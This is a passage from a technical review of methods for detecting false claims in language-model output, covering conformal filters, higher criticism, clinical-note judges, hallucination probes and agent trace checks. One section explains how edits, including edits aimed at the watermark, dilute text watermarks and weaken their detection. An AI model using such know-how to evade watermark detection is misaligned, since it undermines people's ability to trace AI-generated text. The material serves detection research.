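More recent studies confirm that filters can meet their targets, but that doing so has a serious drawback. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested systems that look up documents in several rounds, using earlier results to plan the next search. They used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, with 60 questions from each of three question-answering datasets. They split the answers 100 times, each time using 30 for calibration and 30 for testing.

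Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers had support for every claim. Filtering with a 95% target raised the share to between 96% and 97%, but left most answers empty in five of the six set-ups. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claim. For GPT-4o-mini on Google search questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% reduced the share of non-empty answers from 65% to 10%, while the share of those with full support rose only from 70% to 72%. The higher target therefore improved the overall success rate almost entirely by producing more empty answers.

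The small calibration set may have contributed. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the method has to use the highest of the 30 thresholds (own calculation), so the highest-scoring false claim in the set determines how much of every later answer is kept. The score was also weak evidence that a document supported a claim, because it measured only how similar the claim was to a retrieved document and how similar that document was to the question.

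Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) used a larger calibration set in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. They generated 300 long answers in each of eight categories, such as cities, films and historical events, and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits. When they set an 80% target and used one threshold for all categories, the success rate for Gemma 3 12B's answers ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films.

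The method predicts a suitable threshold from the wording of the prompt and divides each score by it before the usual calibration. This narrowed the range to between 78% and 81% without giving the filter the category. It barely changed how much the filter deleted, which was still about 81% of the correct claims, leaving an average of 4.8 claims per answer. For Mistral 7B, the filter removed 82% of the correct claims and left an average of 3.7 claims per answer.

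| Study | Answers | Chance of no false claim | Calibration answers | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Biographies by GPT-4 | 80% | 49 | About half |
| Cherian and colleagues | Medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% | 2,354 | 24%, or 39% with the trained score |
| Rehman and Yeh | Six set-ups with repeated searches | 90% | 30 | 20–60% |
| Rehman and Yeh | The same six | 95% | 30 | 4–31% |
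| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Eight categories, two models | 80% | 1,680 | 8–21%, depending on category |

The studies used different models, scores and labels, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. All the models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. A current model makes fewer mistakes, so a filter with an equally good score would have to delete less. But the answers in these studies were much shorter than a 1,000-claim report, and the extra deletion needed for longer text would offset some of that gain.

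### Why a share guarantee is harder to prove

A filter that aims for a low share of false claims among the claims it keeps has a technical problem. Suppose the wrong Zorvadine dose had scored 0.90 instead of 0.40. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises and the filter deletes claims one by one.

| Deleted so far | Claims left | False claims left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 40% |
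| Oslo trial | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Oslo trial, kidney dose | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Oslo trial, kidney dose, maximum dose | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Filtering never increases the number of false claims, but it can increase their share. If an answer has one false claim among four, deleting a true claim raises the share from 25% to 33%. The loss is therefore not monotone in the threshold. Standard conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to average losses, looks for the least strict threshold that meets the target on the calibration data. Its proof doesn't apply to this loss because it requires that a stricter threshold never make any answer worse.

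*Conformal Policy Control* avoids this problem by starting from the strictest threshold and relaxing it only while the average loss stays within the target, so the chosen threshold and every stricter one must meet the target. The resulting bound is the target plus a term that depends on how smoothly the loss changes and how much the threshold moves when one calibration example changes. The share of false claims in a single answer jumps whenever the filter deletes a claim, so the smoothness condition fits poorly here, and the experiments are stronger evidence than the bound. Over 25 random splits of the medical answers from Cherian and colleagues, the share of false claims stayed at or below every target tested. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two more conservative methods.

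One of those methods, Learn Then Test, puts an upper confidence bound on the loss at each threshold. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) uses it to filter claims that models make about images. With 400 calibration images and a 10% target, a threshold passes only if the observed share of false claims is 4.6% or lower (own arithmetic). There can be up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, and a Bonferroni correction for testing them all weakens the guarantee from 10% to 17%. The paper's best score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether its own claim is true. With that score, the share of false claims on the test images was never above 7.5%.

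The filter satisfies one kind of FDR guarantee but does badly on the other. In descriptions of everyday scenes by the model LLaVA-1.5, it removed 97% of the false claims, but about 59% of the claims it removed were true. It left 25% of the descriptions empty, compared with 57% for an earlier method that used a separate model to compare text with images.

Random errors in the calibration labels leave more descriptions empty after filtering. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues randomly reversed 5% of the labels, the share of empty descriptions rose from 25% to 54%, and at 15% it reached 77%. The share of false claims stayed below the target because true claims mislabelled as false made the filter stricter. But if a labeller consistently accepted a certain kind of false claim, the filter would learn to let that kind through.

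### Average guarantees and the longest reports

A guarantee that holds on average across all answers can still leave false claims in most long reports. Suppose 90% of a model's answers contain ten claims and 10% contain 1,000, 2% of claims are false in both groups, and the checker has μ = 1.8. With a large calibration set, a single threshold chosen to leave 90% of all answers free of false claims achieves this for about 98% of the short answers but only 16% of the long ones (own arithmetic).

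A threshold calibrated mostly on short answers is too low for long ones. To filter out every false claim in an answer, the threshold must be above the score of the most convincing one, and that score tends to be higher in long answers because they contain more false claims. A guarantee on the average share of false claims has a related weakness. It gives each answer equal weight, so a few long reports with many errors barely affect an average over thousands of short answers.

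The method of Cherian and colleagues could group reports by length, since its features may come from the response as well as the prompt. Their experiments grouped answers by page views, and Rubashevskii and colleagues grouped theirs by subject, so neither shows how well grouping by length would work. With a separate threshold for the 1,000-claim reports in the example, the filter would have to delete 78% of their true claims to meet the 90% target for them. Calibrating that threshold would take at least nine such reports, with about 9,000 claims to label, and a stable result would take many more reports. The guarantee doesn't apply to a report longer than any in the calibration set.

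## Experiments with planted signals and planted errors

The power figures so far come from formulas and simulated scores. To measure power on real text, researchers need to know exactly where the errors are, and the surest way is to plant them. Statisticians have tested higher criticism on text this way, but the signals they planted concern authorship. Experiments with planted factual errors mostly compare prompts and pipelines.

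### Edited sentences in machine-written text

*An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (Kashtan and Kipnis, 2024) tests whether software can detect when a person has rewritten a few sentences of an article that a language model wrote. The null hypothesis is that the model wrote every sentence, so an edited sentence is analogous to a false claim.

They score each sentence by its log-perplexity, which measures how surprising its words are to a language model. For a sentence of T tokens, it is

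−(1/T) × [log₂ P(t₁) + log₂ P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log₂ P(t_T | t₁, …, t_(T−1))]

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. Human sentences tend to score higher than machine-written ones. The scoring model can differ from the one that wrote the article. Here GPT-2 and Phi-2, two small open models, scored text from GPT-3.5 and an older GPT-3 model.

A sentence's p-value is the share of known machine-written sentences that score at least as high. The comparison uses only sentences of the same length, because later tokens are easier to predict, so long sentences score lower on average. Without this adjustment, the test would mistake short machine-written sentences for edited ones and miss long edited ones. Kashtan and Kipnis leave out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, because the score is useless for them, and score only the first 50 tokens of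 very long ones. The opening sentence of a paragraph also tends to be harder to predict, but they don't adjust for that.

The first experiment inserted human sentences at random places in machine-written text on the same subject, using Wikipedia introductions, news articles and scientific abstracts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, higher criticism had some power even in 50-sentence articles with about five human sentences (10%). For a fixed share of human sentences, power generally rose with length, as the theory predicts.

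A second experiment used about 1,000 machine-written articles, averaging 180 sentences, with real Wikipedia sentences inserted. Higher criticism was more accurate than the smallest p-value in every set-up. It also beat a trained classifier that uses one numerical summary of the whole article, which a few odd sentences probably change very little.

The most realistic test used 18 biographies of authors, each 51 to 80 sentences long. A human editor changed between 10% and 29% of the sentences, and every edited version scored higher than its original. With Phi-2 as the scoring model and a 5% significance level, higher criticism flagged 12 of the 18 edited biographies and three of the 18 originals. With GPT-2, it flagged six edited biographies and no originals. The three false alarms with Phi-2 exceed the expected 0.9, though chance would produce three or more about 6% of the time (own arithmetic).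 Dependence between sentences could also explain them, since the critical values came from simulations with independent p-values. Kashtan and Kipnis recommend calibrating on complete unedited articles where possible.

These edits are far more common than the false claims in the drug report. In 17 of the 18 biographies, more than √n sentences were edited, so summing the scores should already work. The exception was a biography of Chekhov with about six edited sentences out of 61, and higher criticism missed it with both scoring models (own arithmetic).

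Like HC⁺, their version of the statistic can't detect one or two edits. It divides the excess by √(i(1 − i/n)) instead of √(n p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)), so a single sentence can raise the statistic to at most about 1, however small its p-value. For articles of this length, the 5% critical value is about 2.1, and at least five sentences must have small p-values to exceed it (own arithmetic).

The Bonferroni test flagged none of the biographies because there were too few calibration sentences. For most sentence lengths, there were only about 100 machine-written sentences to calibrate against, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01. The Bonferroni correction for 60 sentences raises that to 0.6. Higher criticism is less affected by the shortage because it can combine several p-values of 0.01. The same shortage may have weakened the test based on the smallest p-value in the larger comparison, so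 its loss to higher criticism there is weak evidence about which test is better.

### Watermarks diluted by editing

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer adds to a model's text to recognise it later. In the Gumbel-max watermark, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The model then picks the token with the largest value of log(U)/P, where U is the token's number and P is its probability.

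Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers. In human text, the numbers for the tokens that appear are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in watermarked text they tend to be closer to 1. Subtracting a token's number from 1 therefore gives an exact p-value.

Editing weakens the signal, because each number depends on the preceding tokens as well as the current one. If the number depends on five preceding tokens and someone changes 5% of tokens at random, about 26% of tokens lose their signal (own arithmetic). Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, treat the edited text as a sparse mixture with two exponents:

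- The share of tokens that still carry the watermark is ε = n^(−p), so a larger p means a rarer signal.
- The probability that the model picks anything other than its favourite token is Δ = n^(−q), so a larger q means more predictable text and a weaker signal.

Detection is provably possible when q + 2p is below 1 and impossible when it is above 1. Tests that add up a fixed function of each token's number succeed only when q + p is below ½.

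A rough calculation shows where the two lines come from. When the model picks its most likely token, that token's number is almost evenly distributed and gives little evidence. About nεΔ of the surviving tokens are less expected choices, and these have p-values of about Δ or less. A sum over all n tokens has random variation of about √n, so its signal relative to that variation is nεΔ/√n, or n^(½ − p − q). A test that counts only p-values below Δ includes about nΔ chance results, and their number varies by about √(nΔ). Its signal is therefore nεΔ/√(nΔ), or n^((1 − 2p − q)/2). The sum's signal grows with n exactly when q + p is below ½, and the counting test's signal grows exactly when q + 2p is below 1.

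Ignoring constant factors, at 10,000 tokens and q = 0.4, the best test needs about 6% of tokens to keep their signal, while a test based on a sum needs about 40% (own arithmetic).

The right cut-off depends on Δ, which is unknown. Li and colleagues therefore search over cut-offs with a truncated goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the p-values are spread evenly and ignores the very smallest cut-offs. They prove that the test reaches the optimal line even when p and q are unknown. One setting of the test is equivalent to HC⁺, and another is a truncated form of Berk–Jones.

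Truncated tests had a large measured advantage over the sums only on predictable text. The researchers had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue 1,000 news-like documents, and allowed a 1% false-alarm rate. At the lowest temperature, where the model most strongly favours its most probable tokens, the best truncated test had a power of about 70% with 400 tokens, compared with about 40% for the sums. At a medium temperature, most methods reached 99% power with only 100 tokens.

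At a fairly low temperature, replacing 5% of tokens with synonyms cut the power of an existing sum-based test from 87.8% to 64.7%, and edits aimed at the watermark cut it to 30.2%. The truncated test lost less power. In a separate experiment on poems, however, the truncated test tolerated random edits to 39–46% of tokens, only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points more than the best sum-based test.

*Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes another watermark and proves that higher criticism reaches the optimal boundary for it but the sum test doesn't. But in the paper's simulations and language-model experiments, the sum test was more robust, especially on short texts.

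*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares eight goodness-of-fit tests on three watermarks and three open models. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that each of four methods missed at a fairly low temperature, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate. "Best sum" is the best existing sum-based test for each watermark. The Anderson–Darling test adds up deviations over the whole range of p-values, with extra weight at both ends, and the chi-squared test compares counts in equal bins.

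| Watermark | Tokens | Best sum | Truncated higher criticism | Anderson–Darling | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 200 | 18.5% | 21.0% | 15.5% | 18.5% |
| Gumbel-max | 400 | 15.1% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Inverse transform | 200 | 38.7% | 51.0% | 33.6% | 21.8% |
| Inverse transform | 400 | 27.1% | 12.1% | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| SynthID (Google) | 200 | 58.8% | 61.6% | 53.5% | 36.4% |
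| SynthID (Google) | 400 | 44.4% | 25.0% | 24.5% | 10.4% |

Higher criticism missed more texts than the best sum at 200 tokens and fewer at 400, for all three watermarks. Part of the improvement comes from repetition. At low temperatures, models repeat whole phrases, which produces clumps of identical p-values that goodness-of-fit tests detect. When He and colleagues removed the repeats from 200-token texts, these tests did slightly worse than before, about as well as the sums. Repetition can't explain the gain Li and colleagues measured, because their watermark skipped repeated passages.

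No test was consistently best after ordinary edits to text generated at a high temperature. With 20% of words deleted, truncated higher criticism missed 0.4% of texts with the Gumbel-max watermark, and the best sum-based test missed 0.5%. With the inverse transform watermark, truncated higher criticism missed 10.3% and the best sum-based test missed 1.6%.

### What carries over to fact-checking

Searching for the best cut-off can detect a signal that a sum misses, and this is the main result that applies to claims in reports. The sum works better on short texts, which probably applies to reports too, since most have fewer claims than these texts have tokens.

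The exact false-alarm rate doesn't carry over to fact-checking. Li and colleagues could set a 1% false-alarm rate in advance because the key determines the null distribution, and they measured rates between 0.6% and 1.4% on 5,000 human texts. A fact-checker has to estimate its null distribution from claims labelled as true.

The watermark signals are also much more common than false claims. Li and colleagues prove that no test works when p is above ½, meaning that far fewer than √n tokens keep their signal, however unpredictable the text is. But in the model with normally distributed scores, higher criticism is most useful in part of that range. The results differ because a normal score can be so high that a true claim would almost never produce it, while the evidence from a single watermarked token has an upper limit.

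Many checkers have a similar limit. If a judge scores claims from 1 to 5 and gives some true claims the worst score, the evidence from any single claim is limited, and detection again needs roughly √n false claims (own reasoning from the variance of the likelihood ratio). With yes/no scores, only the number of yeses matters, which is why He and colleagues left out a popular watermark that just marks each token as "green" or not.

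Clusters of repeated p-values help to detect watermarks, but in fact-checking they would cause false alarms if a report with no false claims kept restating an obscure fact.

### One planted error in a clinical note

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can check such notes against the transcript. Their main test set has 495 notes with one planted error each and 112 clean notes. They added or altered a detail in 202 of the flawed notes, which creates a false claim, and removed a fact, such as an allergy, from the other 293. An omission leaves no claim to score, so a checker that extracts claims from the note can't find it.

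The study compared eight whole-note judges, all using the same GPT model. The judges differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether they returned a verdict or a score, and whether they ran once or eight times. The main measure was the probability that a judge scores a flawed note below its clean version, with ties counted as half. This probability was between 0.79 and 0.94 for notes with added or altered details and between 0.50 and 0.63 for notes with omissions, where 0.50 is chance.

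A whole-note judge can therefore be good at noticing one false claim, at least in a short note. But this test is easier than a release gate's task, because a gate never has the clean version for comparison. The planted errors may also be too easy to detect. Fox and colleagues gave the best of the eight judges 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection with physician-labelled errors, and its score fell from 0.939 to 0.827, which means it ordered 17% of pairs wrongly, up from 6%. MEDEC supplies no transcript, so the judge had to rely on its medical knowledge, which could explain part of the drop. On single MEDEC texts, it detected 51.3% of the errors at a 10% false-alarm rate.

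Changing the prompt mostly moved the judge's threshold for flagging a text. With an added instruction to check completeness, a judge flagged 96.8% of the flawed MEDEC texts, up from 87.8%, but also 72.9% of the clean ones, up from 52.8%. Its AUROC barely changed.

A fact-by-fact pipeline did better on omissions. One model call lists the facts established in the transcript, without seeing the note. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical importance. The pipeline then checks the note for each of the remaining facts (about 38 on average).

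Averaging real verdicts diluted the signal from omissions. On 131 held-out notes with omissions, averaging the verdicts detected 7.6% of the omissions at a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Flagging a note if any critical fact was absent detected 20.6% at the same rate. Average coverage was 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for flawed ones, a difference of about one fact in 38.

The formula for counting flags predicts a power of about 9% for the average, close to the measured 7.6%. For a note with ten times as many facts and one omission, it predicts about 3.5%, barely above the false-alarm rate (own arithmetic). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the second rule also uses the importance grades. Fox and colleagues chose the rule after seeing these verdicts, and the false-alarm rate comes from only 47 clean notes.

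The next table gives results for omissions on the full test set.

| Check | Omissions detected | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note judge with a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best whole-note judge with a verdict | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Flag if any of about 62 facts is not fully covered | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline, flag if any critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One call that lists the facts and then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

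The third row shows the any-flag rule's worst result. If facts were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 7% per fact would be enough to flag 98.7% of clean notes. Restricting the rule to critical facts solves this for short notes, but with ten times as many critical facts per note, the pipeline would flag about 24% of clean notes instead of 2.7% (own arithmetic).

The last row complicates the case for claim-level checks. It shows a whole-note judge that used a single call, with a prompt written by an optimisation program and enough room to reason. The judge was prompted to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. It detected significantly more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost per note, but with a higher false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold would have lowered its false-alarm rate to 0.9% and its detection rate to 14.3%. The benefit seems to come from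 checking individual facts, whether in separate calls or one long call.

The pipeline's coverage score correctly ordered only 66% of the pairs with added or altered details, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any true ones. The single call correctly ordered 98% of them. A gate that relies on the pipeline would need a separate check for false claims.

Both methods missed nearly all omissions when the removed fact was still stated elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such omissions, the pipeline's rule detected none and the single call detected four. The thresholds also failed on notes from commercial scribes, where the pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes in which reviewers had found no problem.

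### Citations to replaced documents

A checker can also miss an error because its reference material is incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. They wrote 48 answers that each cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced, along with correct answers for comparison. Some of the correct answers cited an RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

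Four judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, and in some conditions a line from a record of which RFCs were still in force. With a correct record, they each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced RFCs as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
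|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did better without the incomplete record. In most of the misses, the judge had the evidence of the replacement but passed the answer without objection. Rewording the entry as "no replacement recorded", which was true, restored few of the lost catches. The warning worked for three judges but also brought back false alarms. With the incomplete record alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of the 48 RFCs that were updated but still valid, and adding the warning raised that to eight.

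Repeated checks help only if their errors are independent, and these weren't, since all four judges lost catches because of the same missing entries.

Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason. This matters because each judge also objected to between 10 and 22 of the 48 correct answers that cited the current RFC, even with no record to mislead it. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, 21%. If a report contained ten such citations and objections were independent, rejecting every report that GPT-5.5 objected to would reject about 90% of correct reports (own arithmetic). The experiment used one citation per answer, so it didn't measure the effect of length.

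### The missing direct test

Neither of these studies of planted factual errors varied document length while keeping the number of errors fixed, or moved the same error from the beginning of a document to the end. Kashtan and Kipnis varied length but kept the share of edits fixed. A limited search found no study that applies higher criticism to claim-level factuality scores, although one may exist.

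Reanalysing the verdicts on the clinical notes can't fill this gap. Each note has only one planted error, and in theory, higher criticism has no advantage over the largest score when there is a single error. The pipeline's verdicts also have only three levels (present, partly present and absent), so higher criticism has few cut-offs to search.

A direct test could use reports of 50, 200 and 1,000 claims, each in a clean version and in versions with one, two, five and twenty planted errors. One checker would score all the claims. Researchers could compare the mean, the count, the minimum, higher criticism and Berk–Jones on the same scores, setting each method's threshold so that it flags 5% of the clean reports. A whole-response judge should be tested on the same reports with the same false-alarm limit.

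The most informative reports would have 1,000 claims and between about six and 31 errors, because in theory higher criticism outperforms the largest score in that range. Some errors should be obvious and others subtle, because higher criticism's advantage shrinks when false claims differ widely in how suspicious they look. The same error should appear early in some reports and late in others.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. For the drug report, the minimum has 18% power, and no test can exceed 28%. Reliably distinguishing these figures takes about 270 flawed reports per method, or fewer if every method gets the same reports (own arithmetic).

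## Comparisons on annotated model outputs

Models' own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones. Several studies have tested checkers on unaltered outputs, using people or other models to label the errors.

### How well checkers rank claims

In the broadest comparison, Bouchard and colleagues had five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) write short texts about 900 subjects. Five hundred prompts asked for biographies, and the other 400 asked for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves or mountains. Each model also wrote ten more versions of each text for the checks based on resampling. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split the texts into claims and compared each claim with the subject's Wikipedia article.

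The texts averaged 80 to 156 words and 22 to 32 claims, depending on the model and dataset, and between 65% and 79% of the claims were correct. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Best graph method | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Questions from claims | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
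| Model's stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Best method for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

The graph methods split every version of a text into claims and link each claim to the versions that entail it. A claim that is central in this graph gets a high score. These methods did better than plain entailment in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.01. They also required about three times as many comparisons, so plain entailment is the more sensible default.

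Sentences were harder to rank than claims. A sentence contained about five claims on average and counted as false if any claim in it was false, so a checker had to notice one error among several correct statements. Between 42% and 65% of sentences were false by this standard.

When the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. For an average biography of 22 claims, that means deleting about five false claims and six true ones, and leaving one false claim among the remaining 11 (own arithmetic).

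Bouchard and colleagues also report that thresholds transferred well between datasets. For Llama 4, a threshold tuned on one dataset lost at most 0.028 in F1 on the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most claims in the answers to the science and geography questions were correct. Accepting all of them would have given an F1 of about 0.85 (own arithmetic), compared with 0.84 for the tuned thresholds.

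### Why the mean beat the minimum

To grade whole texts, the researchers averaged each text's claim scores and correlated the averages with the share of correct claims. Entailment scores had correlations of 0.56 to 0.73 for biographies but only 0.09 to 0.50 for science and geography. On the second dataset, one version of the question-based method did better for every model, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.61, although it was much worse at ranking individual claims. So a method can predict a text's overall accuracy fairly well but be bad at identifying which claims are wrong.

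On average, the minimum's correlations were 0.10 to 0.17 lower than the mean's. The geometric mean's correlations were closer to the ordinary mean's, and were higher in about a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that isolated low-confidence claims are poor indicators of a text's overall factuality, but they still suggest using the minimum for high-risk applications.

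The mean had an advantage because the target was also an average. An average text contained roughly five to ten false claims, so the lowest score nearly always came from a weak claim and gave little information about how many others there were. For a text with 25 claims and a checker with an AUROC of 0.80, an increase from five to ten false claims shifts the mean score by 1.2 standard deviations but the lowest score by only about 0.5 (own arithmetic).

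A release gate depends only on whether a text contains any false claim, and this dataset is hardly suitable for testing that. If errors were independent, fewer than one text in 200 would be free of false claims, even for the most accurate combination of model and dataset. If errors cluster in certain texts, more texts would be free of them, but probably still too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely.

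Even so, at a gate allowed to hold one clean text in twenty, the minimum would detect a single false claim among the 25 only about 9% of the time, and the mean about 8%. With a much better checker, at μ = 4, the figures would be 88% and 20% (own arithmetic). The choice between the two rules matters only when the claim scores are much better than those in this comparison.

### Scores based on the weakest part of a text

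Qiao and colleagues tested their method, Lowest Span Confidence, on two datasets that label a response as hallucinated if any part of it is wrong. These labels match what a gate has to detect. RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data, and annotators found hallucinations in 411 of the 899 responses tested. FELM contains 847 open-ended answers in five domains, including science and mathematics.

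Besides the lowest-scoring pair of neighbouring words, the researchers tried spans of other lengths, from a single word to a whole sentence. The table gives the AUROC for each span length and for perplexity, which averages over the whole response. The short answers come from four question-answering datasets.

| Lowest average over | Short answers | RAGTruth | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
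| Two neighbouring words | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Five neighbouring words | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| One sentence | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Whole response (perplexity) | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The least likely word was the best signal in short answers but worse than chance on RAGTruth. A longer response is more likely to contain an unusual but correct word. Averaging over a few words or a sentence removes some of this noise without letting the rest of the text hide the error. On RAGTruth, two unlikely words were useful only when they were adjacent. Averaging the two least likely words from anywhere in the response gave an AUROC of only 0.44.

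On FELM, two whole-response averages that use the probabilities of all possible next tokens scored 0.63 and 0.65, higher than every width in the table, so the results don't show that judging a response by its weakest part is always better than averaging. These two averages need more information from the model than many commercial services provide.

The RAGTruth result of 0.59 is also weaker than it looks, because it pools three tasks and Lowest Span Confidence beat chance on only one of them. It scored 0.62 on answers to questions, but 0.50 on summaries and 0.49 on descriptions of data. When the researchers paired hallucinated responses with clean ones of similar length from the same task and model, the hallucinated response looked more suspicious in only 52% of pairs.

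Length directly affected false alarms. The next table shows the share of correct short answers that each method flagged at 80% sensitivity.

| Method | Shortest quarter of answers | Longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest word | 25% | 77% |
| Lowest pair of words | 30% | 71% |
| Perplexity | 57% | 54% |

The any-flag formula predicts this pattern. With one threshold for all lengths, the false-alarm rate would rise from 25% to 77% if the longest answers had about five times as many independent words as the shortest (own arithmetic).

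Two RAGTruth responses show when a low local probability helps. One claimed that France "opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", whereas the source passages said that India opposed American involvement. The phrase "opposed Indian" had such a low probability that Lowest Span Confidence ranked the response in the 99.9th percentile for risk, while perplexity ranked it in the 39.5th. The other response gave unsupported instructions for baking eggs in an oven, but the model wrote them with high confidence, and both methods ranked the response in the first percentile. Across RAGTruth, at a 10% false-alarm rate, Lowest Span Confidence caught only 9% of the hallucinated responses that the model had written with high overall confidence.

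*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead. Its detector, HallDetect, checks a text against a source document, which it divides into overlapping chunks of different sizes. A claim's score is the highest probability that any chunk entails it minus the highest probability that any chunk contradicts it. The text's score is the geometric mean of its claims' scores, or zero if any claim scores zero or less. HallDetect flags the text if this score is below about 0.5.

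The exception for scores of zero or less is effectively an any-flag rule, and it gives odd results for long texts. Suppose one claim scores 0.001 and all the others score 0.95. With ten claims, the geometric mean is 0.48 and HallDetect flags the text, but with 20 claims the mean is 0.67 and the text passes. If the weak claim had scored −0.001, HallDetect would flag the text at any length (own arithmetic). A claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts has a score near zero, so a tiny difference in probability could decide whether a long text passes.

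On news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the hallucinated texts, depending on which small language model extracted the claims. Between 58% and 64% of its flags were correct. The same entailment model, applied to the whole article and summary, caught 52%, but 83% of its flags were correct. Some of that difference may come from HallDetect having a looser effective threshold. Oukelmoun and colleagues used one fixed cut-off and didn't measure AUROC, and their comparison changes both whether the summary is split into claims and whether the source is split.

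False alarms were a serious problem on summaries of dialogue. HallDetect's best run there caught 94% of the hallucinated summaries, but only 22% of its flags were correct. If a fifth of the summaries were hallucinated, it must have flagged about 82% of the faithful ones (own arithmetic).

### Names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues got the best results on long answers with probes trained to detect invented entities. They trained a simple linear probe and a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B.

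| Method | AUROC, LongFact | Entities caught at 10% false alarms, LongFact | AUROC, medical questions | AUROC, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The medical questions were not in the training data, so the probes seem to transfer well to new topics. Every method did better on trivia than on long answers, so trivia benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on reports. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples.

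Even the best probe isn't ready for a release gate. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to stop a model mid-answer when the risk of hallucination looked high. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers.

*HalluEntity* provides human labels for the same kind of error. According to Obeso and colleagues, it contains 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, with each hallucinated entity labeled. *HalluEntity* also tests uncertainty scores from 17 language models. Scores based on individual token probabilities flagged too many entities, while methods that used context did better but still fell short. The over-flagging is consistent with the RAGTruth result for single words.

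### Steps in an agent's work

AI agents leave records of their work, called traces, which can be too long for a single judge. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested a system from the evaluation company Deepchecks that judges each step separately, such as a model call or a use of a tool, and applies some checks to the whole run. The test data, called TRAIL, consists of 148 traces with 841 annotated errors, nearly six per trace. Some traces come from GAIA, a set of research tasks, and the rest come from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks with much longer traces.

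GPT-5.4 was the judge in both set-ups below. Localisation accuracy is the share of flagged steps that annotators also marked as errors. The F1 score measures how well the judge identified the kinds of error in a trace.

| Set-up | Localisation, GAIA | Localisation, SWE-bench | Error type F1, GAIA | Error type F1, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace in one call | 29% | 7% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
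| Separate checks | 82% | 86% | 0.55 | 0.70 |

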